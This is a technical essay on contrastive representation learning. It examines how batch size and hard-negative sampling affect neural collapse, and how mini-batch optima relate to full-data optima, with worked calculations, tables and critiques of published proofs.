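Hard-negative sampling can only favour images that are already in the batch. From a batch of 128 images, Robinson and colleagues took the ten closest to a photograph of a monkey. These shared its browns and greens, its fur, or at least showed an animal, whereas a random selection from the same batch did not. With fewer images to choose from, the closest ones resemble the anchor less.

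How much less similar the closest negative is in a smaller batch depends on how the similarities are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the largest of N similarities is on average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean for N = 32, 2.3 for N = 64 and 3.0 for N = 512. Representations that point in random directions in 99 dimensions have similarities with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the closest negative would have a similarity of about 0.21, 0.24 and 0.31 for these three values of N.

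These differences matter once β is high, even though they look small. If similarities are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the supply of negatives is unlimited, weighting negatives by exp(β × similarity) raises the average similarity of those sampled by βσ². At σ = 0.10, β = 10 raises it by one standard deviation, which a batch of 32 can roughly supply. β = 30 raises it by three standard deviations, and a batch of 32 typically contains no negative that far above the mean.

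Real classes are more clustered than a normal distribution, because an anchor's hardest negatives may nearly all belong to one neighbouring class. Suppose images of the neighbouring class have similarity 0.5 to the anchor and images of all other classes have similarity 0. The next table gives the share of draws that fall in the neighbouring class in labelled training, averaged over random batches.

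| Hardness β | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 | Unlimited batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 23% | 35% | 57% | 60% |
| 30 | 27% | 47% | 99% | 100% |

At β = 0, batches with several images of the neighbour make up for those with none, so the neighbour's average share of the draws does not depend on batch size. At high β they no longer make up for them, because a single image of the neighbour already accounts for most of the draws and a second adds little. At β = 30, the average share is the chance that the neighbour is in the batch.

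The table supports the idea that small batches weaken hard negatives, but it also suggests that this cannot fully explain the failure at 32. With β = 10, the neighbour still gets 23% of the draws in a batch of 32. That is twice its share with β = 5 in a batch of 512, where Jiang and colleagues observed neural collapse. (If the neighbour's similarity to the anchor is above about 0.7, the second share is larger.) So at β = 10 the hardest class probably got enough emphasis on average. The settings differ more in how unevenly that emphasis is spread across updates. In the batch of 32, the neighbour gets no draws in 73% of updates and more than 80% of the draws in the rest.

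### Drawing more negatives from the same batch

The program draws 256 negatives for each pair at every batch size, so the number of negatives in this experiment does not depend on the batch size. In a batch of 32, uniform sampling draws each candidate about eight times. The repeats make the average over the batch more exact but add no new images or classes.

Jiang and colleagues found that results changed little between 32 and 512 draws. Drawing 32 negatives uniformly from a batch of 512 yields about 31 different images, the same number available to an anchor in a batch of 32. Having few different negatives per anchor is therefore unlikely to be harmful by itself, at least when they come from a large pool. The comparison can't establish whether the pool is what matters, because a batch of 512 also averages the gradient over 16 times as many anchors and supplies more classmates.

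### Anchors without classmates

When an anchor is its own positive, as the program allows, their similarity is the vector's squared length. This is greatest when the vector has length one, and it does not depend on the vector's direction. Such a pair can lengthen a representation and push it away from negatives, but cannot pull it towards its class.

The loss averages over an anchor's positives. An anchor with M classmates in the batch has M + 1 positives, including itself, so each gets 1/(M + 1) of the weight. Averaged over random batches of size N, the anchor's own share is (1 − 0.99^N)/(0.01N). Its classmates together get the remaining 14% in a batch of 32, 26% in a batch of 64 and 81% in a batch of 512.

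This shortage does not average out over an epoch. An oak image eventually shares a batch with every class, but at a batch size of 32, about 73% of its updates include no other oak image to pull it towards its class, so the average pull remains weak. The effect would be hard to see in the theory, because neural collapse minimises the labelled loss for either kind of positive, and the shortage would only make that optimum harder to reach.

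Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. The runs with SimCLR's positives, which also lacked any direct pull between photographs of the same class, never reached neural collapse. But the random alterations could have caused that, and training succeeded with noisy copies on the synthetic data, so classmates are not always necessary. Training also succeeded at a batch size of 64 with only a quarter of the weight on classmates, which is another reason for caution.

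Batches can be drawn so that every image has a classmate. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100, 500 and 2,000 that contained exactly 10, 50 and 200 images of each class. With 100 classes and a batch of 32, drawing two images from each of 16 classes would give every anchor a classmate but reduce the number of classes from about 27 to 16. If neural collapse then returned, the missing classmates would be the better explanation. If it became even less likely, the missing classes would be.

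### Hard negatives without labels

In the unlabelled runs, the program draws negatives from the whole batch, so a negative may be a classmate or the anchor itself. Under uniform sampling this is rare enough to do little harm. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses the fact that, with C classes, about 1/C of a random batch shares the anchor's class. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) bounds the difference between the unlabelled loss and one that leaves out same-class negatives. For balanced classes, these draws do not change the optimum either. In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) proved that neural collapse minimises the unlabelled loss even if the anchor and its positive are not independent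 draws from their class. This settles a question that Jiang and colleagues had left open, but only for uniform sampling.

Hard sampling greatly changes these proportions. At neural collapse, a same-class image's similarity to the anchor exceeds that of an image from another class by 100/99. With β = 5, the same-class image gets exp(5 × 100/99) ≈ 156 times the weight. The table shows the resulting share of draws that return the anchor or a classmate.

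| Hardness β | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| 5 | 86% | 78% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

With larger batches, unlabelled training came near neural collapse only at a hardness of β = 5. At that hardness, the share of genuine negatives falls from 37% in a batch of 512 to 14% in a batch of 32, which is consistent with the failure to come near collapse at 32. But the share changes gradually, and the calculation doesn't explain why 22%, at a batch size of 64, should be enough and 14% too little.

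Most of the increase comes from drawing the anchor as its own negative. This accounts for 11% of the draws in a batch of 512 and 73% in a batch of 32, where there are few other examples to draw. Such a draw is mostly wasted because it cannot turn the anchor's vector, for the same reason that a self-positive cannot. If the program excluded the anchor from its own negatives, the pattern would reverse. Classmates would make up about 58% of the draws at 512 but only 23% at 32, because most small batches contain no classmate to draw. The high share of false negatives at 32 therefore comes from this program, not from small batches in general. Excluding the anchor would be an easy way to test whether it contributed to the failure.

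Without labels, classmates do more harm in the batch than out of it. Consider an anchor with one classmate in a batch of 32, close to neural collapse and with β = 5, and measure the strength of attraction or repulsion by how fast the loss changes with the similarity between the two images. The classmate attracts the anchor with a strength of 0.243 as a positive and repels it with a strength of 0.235 as a negative. These nearly cancel, which leaves little to hold the class together. With labels, the attraction would be 0.133 and there would be no repulsion.

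Lowering β would reduce the false negatives, which are less common at β = 2 in a batch of 32 than at β = 5 in a batch of 512. But β = 2 did not bring unlabelled training near neural collapse even with the large batch. To be useful, β has to be high enough to emphasise neighbouring classes and low enough to avoid emphasising the anchor's own class. In this program, a smaller batch lowers the upper limit without making β = 2 any more effective. Nguyen and colleagues still list the optimum under hard-negative sampling as an open problem, so no theorem gives the exact limits.

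### Experiments on hard negatives and batch size

The effect of false negatives has the longest experimental record. In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary SimCLR training on CIFAR-10 with a version that used labels to keep same-class images out of the negatives, and the version with labels was more accurate. They then derived a correction, later used by Robinson and colleagues, that needs no labels and estimates the same-class contribution from the positives. It raised accuracy by 4.26 percentage points on STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

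The correction also worked better with more negatives, which in SimCLR means larger batches. Chuang and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error with a term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of negatives. That term is about four times as large for a batch of 32 as for a batch of 512. Small batches therefore make it harder to correct for false negatives, regardless of how many false negatives they contain.

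Robinson and colleagues extended this method to favour hard negatives. With 510 negatives per anchor, which corresponds to a batch of 256, hard sampling improved on SimCLR by 3 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 7.3 on STL10. On CIFAR-10 it gave a slight gain with few negatives and none with more. The CIFAR-10 result contradicts a simple rule that hard sampling needs large batches. It fits an explanation in terms of classes, since with only ten of them even a batch of 32 contains any given class about 96% of the time. Another of their experiments supports the role of false negatives. Accuracy rose with β and then levelled off when they used labels to choose the positives, which also made the correction accurate. Without labels, accuracy eventually fell as β increased.

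They also tried hard sampling with 65,536 stored representations from earlier batches, so the number of negatives didn't depend on the batch size. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.08% to 88.47%, which is too small a gain to conclude much from either way. None of these experiments from 2020 measured neural collapse.

Ochieng (2025), in *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning*, tested the effect of a batch's variety without changing its size, training SimCLR on 100 classes of ImageNet with batches of 256. One method built each batch image by image, each time adding whichever of 64 candidates was least similar to the images already chosen. The network reached 67.5% accuracy in 15% less time than with random batches, and final accuracy was the same. Variety evidently affects the speed of training, which makes the explanation by Jiang and colleagues more plausible. But if variety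 affected only the speed, a longer run with batches of 32 should eventually reach neural collapse.

Ochieng measures the variety in a batch by its effective rank, 1/tr(Σ²), where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the batch. This is roughly the number of directions over which the batch is spread. Even for a network at neural collapse in 99 dimensions, a random batch of 32 has an effective rank of only about 24, compared with 39 for a batch of 64 and 83 for a batch of 512. A single small batch therefore gives the network little information about most of the space, even when the representations as a whole fill it.

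Ochieng's method puts dissimilar images in the same batch, whereas hard-negative methods group similar ones. *Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining* (2025) takes the second approach, building batches whose members are strong negatives for each other. These approaches conflict only partly, because Ochieng found training fastest at moderate diversity. When images are very similar, the negatives are redundant, and when they are very dissimilar, the loss weights the negatives almost equally. Negatives can also be too hard. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Efficient Hard Negative Sampling in Contrastive Learning* (2025) recounts earlier work in which choosing the hardest examples from the entire data set made training collapse with the triplet loss, a relative of InfoNCE. A random batch offers some protection because it seldom contains the most extreme cases.

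*Concrete Jungle* (2026) measured the ratio of the gradient from the hard negative to the total pull towards the positive. The ratio fell from above 0.32 at a batch size of 256 to below 0.20 at 1,024, whereas the argument so far would suggest that hard negatives gain influence as batches grow. The likely reason is that the paper concerns mined hard negatives, which the training procedure supplies deliberately. If the hard negative is there at every batch size, a larger batch only adds easy negatives that compete with it. In random batches, a larger batch also makes it more likely that a hard negative is present.

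Even so, reducing the batch from 1,024 to 256 worsened results by 2.16% on general visual tasks and 1.18% on tests of compositional understanding, such as recognizing how the parts of a scene relate. The stronger relative influence of the hard negative did not make up for whatever else the smaller batch lacked. This supports the conclusion from the calculation for β = 10 that the strength of hard negatives explains only part of the effect of batch size. However, both batch sizes are much larger than 32, and the paper reports accuracy rather than the arrangement of class means.

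### Uneven batches and uneven data sets

A batch of 32 images is a very uneven sample of 100 classes. On average, 23 classes appear once, four appear more than once and 73 are missing. Which classes these are is random in every batch. If the program reshuffles the images before each epoch, every pair of images is equally likely to share a batch, so no class has a lasting advantage. The unevenness adds noise to each update without favouring a different arrangement of the classes.

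Unevenness in the data set itself is present in every average and does change the optimum. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 1,500 images of one CIFAR-10 class and 750 of each of two others, with two output dimensions. Equal classes would form an equilateral triangle, with all inner products at −0.5. Here, when negatives came only from other classes, the large class had an inner product of about −0.69 with each small class, and the small classes had one of −0.05 with each other. The angle between the small classes was therefore about 93 degrees instead of 120. When negatives came from all classes, the values were −0.63 and −0.21. (The paper's text describes the small classes as closer in the second case, but a direct minimisation of the two losses confirms the values given here.)

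The large class has this effect because it supplies more of the negatives. Moving away from it reduces the loss more often than moving away from the other small class, so both small classes shift to the far side and come closer together. If the large class is large enough, they merge. In a second data set of 2,700, 150 and 150 images, the two small classes merged at a point directly opposite the large class. Nguyen and colleagues call this minority collapse. For InfoNCE with negatives from all classes, they proved that minority collapse is optimal whenever one class makes up at least 92.92% of the data and the rest are equally small. It happened here at 90%, so classes can also merge below the theorem's threshold.

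Both networks trained on reshuffled batches of 512, so the class proportions in each batch varied randomly around those of the data set. In the first experiment, the inner products still matched the calculated optimum to within about 0.002. This is a weak test, because the proportions vary little with three classes and such large batches. But the result fits the view that the random variation averages out and the data set's proportions determine where the classes end up.

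## When training in batches has the same optimum as training on all the data

A batch size of 32 could prevent neural collapse in two ways. The loss computed in small batches might have its minimum at a different arrangement, or the minimum might be the same but training might fail to reach it. Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) studied the first possibility in the free-vector model in *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss*. In the cases they could solve, the average loss over all possible batches has the same optimum as the loss over the whole data set, whatever the batch size. If training uses only some of the batches, the optimum can be different.

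### The loss over all possible batches

Cho and colleagues consider training without labels on N positive pairs, such as two altered copies of each of N photographs. The copies of photograph i have unit-length representations uᵢ and vᵢ in d dimensions. Each uᵢ is an anchor, with vᵢ as its positive and the other v's as negatives. They then add the same loss with the roles of u and v exchanged. The values below are for one direction only, with τ = 1.

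The full loss compares each anchor with N − 1 negatives, while a batch of B pairs supplies only B − 1. The 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 can form about 10¹¹⁵ different batches of 32, so a run can use only a tiny fraction of them. But with randomly drawn batches, the updates follow, on average, the gradient of the mean loss over all possible batches, so that mean is the effective training objective.

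The ratio of the mean batch loss to the full loss depends on the representations. With four pairs and batches of two, representations at right angles to each other have a full loss of 0.744 and a mean batch loss of 0.313, or 42% of the full loss. If all representations are at the same point, the values are 1.386 and 0.693, or 50%. The slopes also differ. In the full loss with many examples, a negative at the same point as the anchor gets e², or 7.4, times the weight of one on the opposite side. In a batch of two, it gets only 4.2 times the weight, because the close negative makes up half of the denominator.

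Even so, Cho and colleagues proved that both losses have the same optimum in two cases. If N is at most d + 1, the optimum is a simplex arrangement of N vectors, with both copies of each photograph at the same point. Each photograph corresponds to a class in labelled training. If N = 2d, the optimum is a cross-polytope, which has one vector in each direction along each axis. The vectors form a cross for d = 2 and point to the corners of an octahedron for d = 3. The proof for N = 2d considers only arrangements in which uᵢ = vᵢ and every vector has an exact opposite. Cho and colleagues conjecture that the best arrangement is always of this kind. In a simulation with eight pairs in four dimensions, gradient descent from random starting points reached the cross-polytope.

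Other cases with more than d + 1 pairs remain open, including most real training without labels. A simplex arrangement of 50,000 photographs would need 49,999 dimensions, and SimCLR's output has 128. Simulations with eight pairs in three and five dimensions suggest that the batch and full-data optima agree in such cases too. *Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning* (2024) covers a related family, kernel contrastive losses, whose expected value does not depend on batch size. A loss has this property if it is a sum of terms for pairs of examples, because averaging over random batches is then the same as averaging over all pairs. InfoNCE lacks this property because it takes the logarithm of a sum.

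In the version published in 2024, Cho and colleagues allow any temperature. They also show that a linear encoder can produce the optimal arrangement if it has enough dimensions and the inputs are linearly independent. The theory still doesn't cover deep networks with a limited number of weights.

### Why the batch size drops out

In a batch, the loss for anchor j is

log ( 1 + Σₖ exp(uⱼ·vₖ − uⱼ·vⱼ) )

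where k runs over the other B − 1 members of the batch. The proof for N ≤ d + 1 finds a lower bound for the mean of this quantity in four steps.

1. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the sum is at least (B − 1) exp(t), where t is the average exponent for this anchor in this batch.
2. The function log(1 + (B − 1)eᵗ) is also convex, so its mean over all anchors and batches is at least its value at the overall average of t.
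3. Any two examples share the same number of batches, namely the number of ways to choose the other B − 2 members from the remaining N − 2 examples. The overall average of t is therefore the average over all pairs of different examples in the data set, which equals ((Σ uᵢ)·(Σ vᵢ) − N Σ uᵢ·vᵢ) / (N(N − 1)).
4. For vectors of length one, this expression is at least −N/(N − 1), with equality when uᵢ = vᵢ for every i and the vectors sum to zero.

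The mean batch loss is therefore at least log(1 + (B − 1) exp(−N/(N − 1))). A simplex arrangement attains this bound because all its negatives are equally similar to the anchor, so both uses of Jensen's inequality hold with equality. Setting B = N gives the bound for the full loss. The batch size appears only in the factor B − 1, so it affects the minimum value of the loss but not which arrangement attains it.

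### What happens when batches are missing

Cho and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four pairs in three dimensions. There are six possible batches of two, and the loss over all six is lowest when the embeddings form a regular tetrahedron. If training uses only the batches {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the loss doesn't depend on how similar example 1 is to example 3 or 4. It is lowest when 1 and 2 are opposite each other and 3 and 4 are too, whatever the angle between the line through 1 and 2 and the line through 3 and 4. A direct calculation gives the following losses.

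| Arrangement | Batches {1, 2} and {3, 4} only | All six batches | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tetrahedron | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.583 |
| Two perpendicular lines | 0.127 | 0.251 | 0.627 |
| All four on one line | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.820 |

The last arrangement is an extreme dimensional collapse, because the four examples sit on two points and use only one of the three dimensions. It has the lowest possible loss on the two batches but the highest full loss of the three arrangements. Its similarities also vary more than those in the tetrahedron, which all equal −1/3. *On The Similarities Of Embeddings In Contrastive Learning* (2025) links smaller batches to a higher variance of this kind.

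With batches of two, leaving out a single batch is enough to move the optimum. Cho and colleagues prove this by giving an arrangement with a lower loss than the simplex. With four examples and the batch {1, 2} missing, the loss doesn't penalise putting examples 1 and 2 on the same point, because no remaining batch contains both. Doing so and spacing the three occupied points 120 degrees apart lowers the loss over the other five batches from 0.234 to 0.201. Moving examples 3 and 4 a little further from the shared point lowers it to about 0.195.

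For larger batches, they prove that the optimum changes if some pair of examples never shares a batch, or if training reuses one fixed partition of the data into batches. Their abstract states that the two optima agree "if and only if" training includes every possible batch, which is too strong for batches of three or more. Seven examples can form seven batches of three in which every pair shares exactly one batch. These are only 7 of the 35 possible batches, but the simplex is still the optimum, because step 3 of the proof above requires only that every pair share the same number of batches.

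When N ≤ d + 1 and all batches have the same size, it is also necessary that every pair of examples share a batch equally often. At a simplex arrangement, each example is pushed away from every other in proportion to how often the two share a batch. The parts of these pushes perpendicular to the example's own embedding cancel only if those frequencies are equal. This condition is much weaker than requiring training on every possible batch, and reshuffling the data before each epoch satisfies it on average.

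### A gap in the theorem on labelled batches

Jiang and colleagues make a broader claim about fixed batches in supervised contrastive training, but it is false as stated. They split a data set with classes of equal size into disjoint batches, which may differ in size and class mix, and argue that neural collapse minimises the total loss over these batches. From this they conclude that, under certain conditions, neural collapse can occur at any batch size. An example with four classes shows why neural collapse need not minimise the total loss.

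Suppose four equally large classes are split into two batches, one with all the images of classes 1 and 2 and the other with all the images of classes 3 and 4. This split meets the conditions of the claim. Jiang and colleagues weight each batch by the inverse of its size, which makes no difference here because the batches are equally large. Negatives come from the other classes in the same batch, so an anchor from class 1 is compared only with negatives from class 2.

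If each class sits on a single point, with class 1 opposite class 2 and class 3 opposite class 4, every positive has similarity 1 to its anchor and every negative has similarity −1. The average loss is then log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.127. The four-class simplex arrangement, whose loss is supposed to be the lower bound, has negatives at similarity −1/3 and a loss of log(1 + e^(−4/3)), or 0.234. The number of negatives drawn doesn't matter, because the program averages over them and they are all equally similar to the anchor.

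The first two steps of the proof are sound and are the same as in Theorem 2. After these steps, the average similarity between anchors and negatives *within the same batch* remains. Jiang and colleagues then equate this average with the average over all pairs of images from different classes, citing the law of iterated expectation. The law would justify this step if the negatives came from the whole data set. In the example, the average within batches is −1, while the average over all pairs of images from different classes is −1/3.

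The proof works if the batches are drawn at random. With classes of equal size and a fixed batch size, any two images from different classes are then equally likely to serve as anchor and negative. The average within batches, taken over all random batches, therefore equals the average over all pairs, and the rest of the proof holds. (A batch with only one class has no negatives and can be ignored.) Hard-negative sampling does not change the optimum, either here or for the loss over the whole data set.

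The program in Jiang and colleagues' paper samples its batches, so their conclusion about batch size probably applies to their experiments, even though their proof does not establish it. With 100 classes, departing from neural collapse would also lower the loss only slightly under a fixed partition. A batch with 27 equally common classes, about the number in a random batch of 32, has a minimum loss of 0.303, compared with 0.311 at the simplex arrangement of all 100 classes. But the arrangement can still change a lot when the loss falls only slightly. In the free-vector model with a fixed partition, nothing ties the images of a class in one batch to the images of the same class in another.

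### Choosing batches with a high loss

Training on random batches may be slow to reach the optimum even when it is the right one. Cho and colleagues analyse four examples in a plane that start almost on one line, with examples 1 and 2 nearly together at one end and 3 and 4 at the other. This start is close to the collapsed arrangement in the table above, whereas the optimum in two dimensions is a cross. Near the line, the gradient is proportional to the small angle between the vectors and the line, so training moves away from the line slowly.

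Of the six possible batches of two, only {1, 2} and {3, 4} push the nearly coincident examples apart. Two others, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, push them weakly back towards the line, and the remaining two do almost nothing. A random draw therefore picks a useful batch only a third of the time, while choosing the batch with the highest loss picks one every time. Cho and colleagues derived lower bounds on the number of updates each method needs, and the bound for high-loss selection is about a quarter of the bound for random batches. High-loss selection was also faster in their simulation, though comparing lower bounds does not prove that it is four times as fast. The bounds also leave out the work of computing six losses to choose each batch.

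Choosing batches by their loss puts some examples together more often than others. This would move the optimum if the choice were permanent, but the choice depends on the current representations. At a simplex arrangement, all batches have the same loss, so none is favored. At any other arrangement, the selected batches have an average loss at least as high as random ones. The simplex therefore remains the optimum when there are enough dimensions, for the same reason that it does under hard-negative sampling with labels. Cho and colleagues also proved that such a method converges in the sense that the expected gradient becomes small. This doesn't guarantee reaching the optimum, since the gradient is also small at a saddle point such as the line.

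Computing the loss of every possible batch is infeasible for a real data set, so Cho and colleagues bound the loss of a batch from below by a sum over pairs of its members. They treat the examples as the nodes of a graph, with heavier edges between examples that would produce a higher loss together. Good batches are groups of equal size with as little weight as possible on the edges between groups. Spectral clustering finds such groups approximately, using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge weights, and a further step makes the groups equal in size. To save time, the program first divides the data at random into sets of 1,280 images and splits each set into 40 batches of 32.

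A set of 1,280 CIFAR-100 images contains about 13 per class, so each anchor has a much wider choice of hard negatives than in a random batch of 32. The method draws negatives from this larger pool without enlarging the batch.

Cho and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for 100 epochs with batches of 32. They used SimCLR and also SogCLR, a method designed to minimize the loss over all negatives, from *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They tested whether the model, given one altered copy of a validation image, could find the other among the copies of all validation images. The table gives the percentage of correct first choices, as reported in the 2023 version of their paper. The middle column shows a simpler method that keeps the 150 highest-loss batches out of every 1,500 random ones.

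| Data set and method | Random batches | Highest-loss random batches | Spectral clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 46.91 | 47.55 | 56.67 |
| CIFAR-100, SogCLR | 12.34 | 13.88 | 47.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SimCLR | 57.88 | 59.34 | 68.07 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SogCLR | 16.70 | 20.43 | 54.20 |

With SimCLR, spectral clustering gained about ten percentage points on both data sets, while choosing among random batches gained less than two, probably because 32 random images seldom include many that are hard to tell apart, so even the hardest of 1,500 random batches is not very hard. The very large gains with SogCLR are more difficult to interpret because the baseline may have been poorly tuned. SogCLR is meant to work well with small batches, yet with random batches it did far worse than SimCLR.

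Most of the gain disappeared on a harder test with images altered by noise, blur and other corruptions. Spectral clustering raised SimCLR's accuracy from 31.3% to 32.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 33.2% to 33.8% on Tiny ImageNet. The gains with SogCLR were 6.4 and 4.7 points.

A network does well on both tests by telling individual images apart, as the loss trains it to do. Neither test measures whether images of the same class end up together. Since the method uses no labels, its clusters probably contain many images of the same class, which then serve as each other's negatives. This could help the network find an image's other copy but make its representations worse for classification. *HOBIT*, by Dutta, Nagalapatti and Prabhu, later also reorders the training examples at every epoch to get harder negatives within each batch, but neither paper tests the effect on neural collapse.

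### What batch size can still change

For labelled training with random batches, the repaired theorem gives the same optimum at batch sizes of 32, 64 and 512, with or without hard negatives. The failure that Jiang and colleagues observed at 32 must therefore come from the course of training (its length, the noise in the updates, the optimiser, or which examples happened to share a batch), not from small batches having a different optimum. The exception is training on a fixed partition, where the optimum depends on how the data is divided into batches.

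Unlabelled training with hard negatives is another exception. In the program that Jiang and colleagues used, smaller batches raise the share of same-class images among the negatives. Batch size thus changes the loss in a way the counting argument does not cover, and may also change the optimum.

Training on all possible batches puts every pair of images together in some batch, but a real training run may be too short to do so. With reshuffling, two given CIFAR-100 images share a batch of 32 on average once every 1,600 epochs or so. After 400 epochs, 78% of all pairs have never shared a batch, compared with 60% for batches of 64 and 1.6% for batches of 512. In the free-vector model, the loss does not directly push apart two images that never share a batch. A real network is more constrained because it gives similar images similar representations, and each class shares batches with every other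 class many times in a single epoch. Missing pairs should therefore matter less for arranging 100 class means than for separating 50,000 individual images, which is the aim of training without labels.

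## SimCLR on CIFAR-100 at five batch sizes: how evenly images are separated

*On The Similarities Of Embeddings In Contrastive Learning* (Chungpa Lee, Sehee Lim, Kibok Lee and Jy-yong Sohn, ICML 2025) studies how unevenly images are spread when many pairs never share a batch. The measure is the variance of the similarity across all pairs of different images, called negatives. It is zero when the images form a simplex, and it grows when some pairs are close together and others far apart.

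The average similarity does not show how evenly the images are separated. Lee and colleagues prove that, for vectors of length one, the average similarity of positives is at most 1 plus the amount by which the average similarity of negatives exceeds −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of images. If the two copies of every image coincide, the average similarity of negatives is therefore at least −1/(n − 1). If the vectors also average to zero, it is exactly −1/(n − 1), however unevenly the images are separated.

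### The variance under a fixed partition

Suppose training splits n images into batches of m and reuses the same batches in every epoch. Theorem 5.5 describes the optimum for a network that can map each image anywhere in a space of at least m − 1 dimensions. It holds for InfoNCE, SimCLR's loss and several related losses, including the sigmoid loss at some settings. At other settings, the sigmoid loss rewards separating negatives so strongly that positives no longer coincide. The argument has three steps.

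1. No term of the loss connects two batches, so each batch reaches its own optimum. Its m images form a simplex arrangement with similarities of −1/(m − 1), and the two copies of each image coincide.
2. The vectors in each batch sum to zero, so the similarities between any two batches also sum to zero. The average over all negative pairs is then −1/(n − 1), the same as at the optimum of the full loss.
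3. Squared similarities don't cancel in this way. Pairs within batches contribute 1/((m − 1)(n − 1)) to the average squared similarity. Pairs from different batches contribute nothing if the batches occupy perpendicular subspaces. They contribute the most, (n − m)/((m − 1)(n − 1)), if all batches share one subspace of m − 1 dimensions.

Subtracting the square of the average similarity gives

(n − m) / ((m − 1)(n − 1)²) ≤ variance ≤ n(n − m) / ((m − 1)(n − 1)²)

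The upper limit is n times the lower one. Both fall as the batches grow, and both reach zero when a single batch holds all the data. The lower limit needs (n/m)(m − 1) dimensions, which for CIFAR-100 in batches of 32 is about 48,400. (The published proof describes the lower limit as a case in which the product of two orthogonal matrices is zero, which is impossible. The limit itself is correct, because only the overlap between the subspaces has to vanish.)

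Cho and colleagues give an example of four images in three dimensions, with the fixed batches {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The loss does not depend on the angle between the line through 1 and 2 and the line through 3 and 4, so the example shows both limits.

| Arrangement | Similarities within batches | Similarities between batches | Variance | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular lines | −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2/9 | 2 |
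| Two lines at 60 degrees | −1, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2 | 7/18 | 2 |
| One shared line | −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 8/9 | 1 |
| Regular tetrahedron (optimum of the full loss) | −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 0 | 3 |

The average similarity is −1/3 in every row, and the first three arrangements have the same loss on the two batches.

### From uneven similarities to few directions

The paper discusses variance and not dimensions, but the most direct theoretical link between small batches and dimensional collapse can be inferred from its theorem. With fixed batches of m images, the loss can reach its minimum even if the images span only m − 1 dimensions. SimCLR's output has 128 dimensions, so 97 could be left empty with batches of 32, 65 with batches of 64, and only one with batches of 128. In the most extreme case, every batch of 32 would use the same 32 points, with more than 1,500 images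 on each.

Variance and the number of directions measure the same property. For a large set of unit vectors, the average squared similarity equals 1 divided by the effective rank, the measure that Ochieng applied to single batches. If the vectors average to zero, the variance of their similarities is almost exactly the same value. When all batches of 32 share 31 dimensions, the upper limit on the variance for CIFAR-100 is 0.0322, very close to 1/31.

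The loss allows this collapse but does not encourage it. If gradient descent moves the vectors freely from random starting points, each batch forms its simplex in its own random orientation, and two vectors from different batches are no more aligned than two random directions. The variance would then be about 1/128, or 0.0078, whether the batches hold 32 images or 128, and the images as a whole would spread across all 128 dimensions.

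A real network is different because all batches share its weights. If the network is biased towards using few directions, as Jing and colleagues showed for linear networks with implicit regularisation, a fixed partition into small batches removes most of what would counteract that bias. Minimising the loss then requires only m − 1 directions, and using more doesn't lower it. Reshuffling counteracts the bias because any two images can then appear in the same batch.

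### A harder push on each negative

Lee and colleagues also prove a result about single updates, their Theorem 5.6. Take two images i and j that are in the batch, and ask how fast the InfoNCE loss rises with the similarity between them. The slope is proportional to

(p + q) / (mτ)

where p is the share of this pair in the denominator of the loss when i is the anchor, and q is its share when j is the anchor. Removing other images from the batch raises this slope in two ways. Fewer anchors share the average, so 1/m grows, and fewer terms share the denominator, so p and q grow. Each negative in a small batch therefore gets a harder push than it would get in a larger batch that also contained it.

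The first of these effects is mostly a change of scale, because the pull towards the positive has the same factor 1/m, and a learning rate proportional to the batch size cancels that factor exactly. Lee and colleagues scaled the learning rate this way, so only the effect of the smaller denominator remained.

The theorem is compatible with the idea that small batches weaken hard negatives, because it compares batches that both contain the pair, whereas hard negatives lose influence in small batches largely because they are usually absent. As an example, suppose the temperature is 0.2, the positive has similarity 1, one particular image is a hard negative with similarity 0.8, and all other negatives have similarity 0.

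| | Batch of 32 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the denominator for the hard negative, if present | 23.4% | 7.7% |
| Share for one easy negative, if the hard one is absent | 0.56% | 0.15% |
| Ratio of the two shares | 42 | 50 |
| Chance per epoch that the hard negative is in the anchor's batch | 0.06% | 1.02% |
| Average share per epoch for the hard negative | 0.015% | 0.078% |

In a batch of 32, the hard negative gets three times the share of the push that it gets in a batch of 512, as the theorem requires. But it appears with the anchor one sixteenth as often, so over an epoch it gets only about a fifth as much push. The push on easy negatives falls by nearly the same factor, so the relative emphasis changes only modestly. The hard negative gets 42 times the push of an easy one with batches of 32 and 50 times with batches of 512, and the ratio would be 55 in an unlimited batch.

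The ratio falls in small batches for the same reason it falls under hard-negative sampling at high β. A very similar image rarely appears in the batch, and its effect when it does appear does not fully compensate for the batches without it. The drop would be larger with a whole class of hard negatives instead of one.

The measurements in *Concrete Jungle*, where the hard negative is present at every batch size, fit this account. As a remedy, the paper recommends adding a margin to the loss and keeping the large batch.

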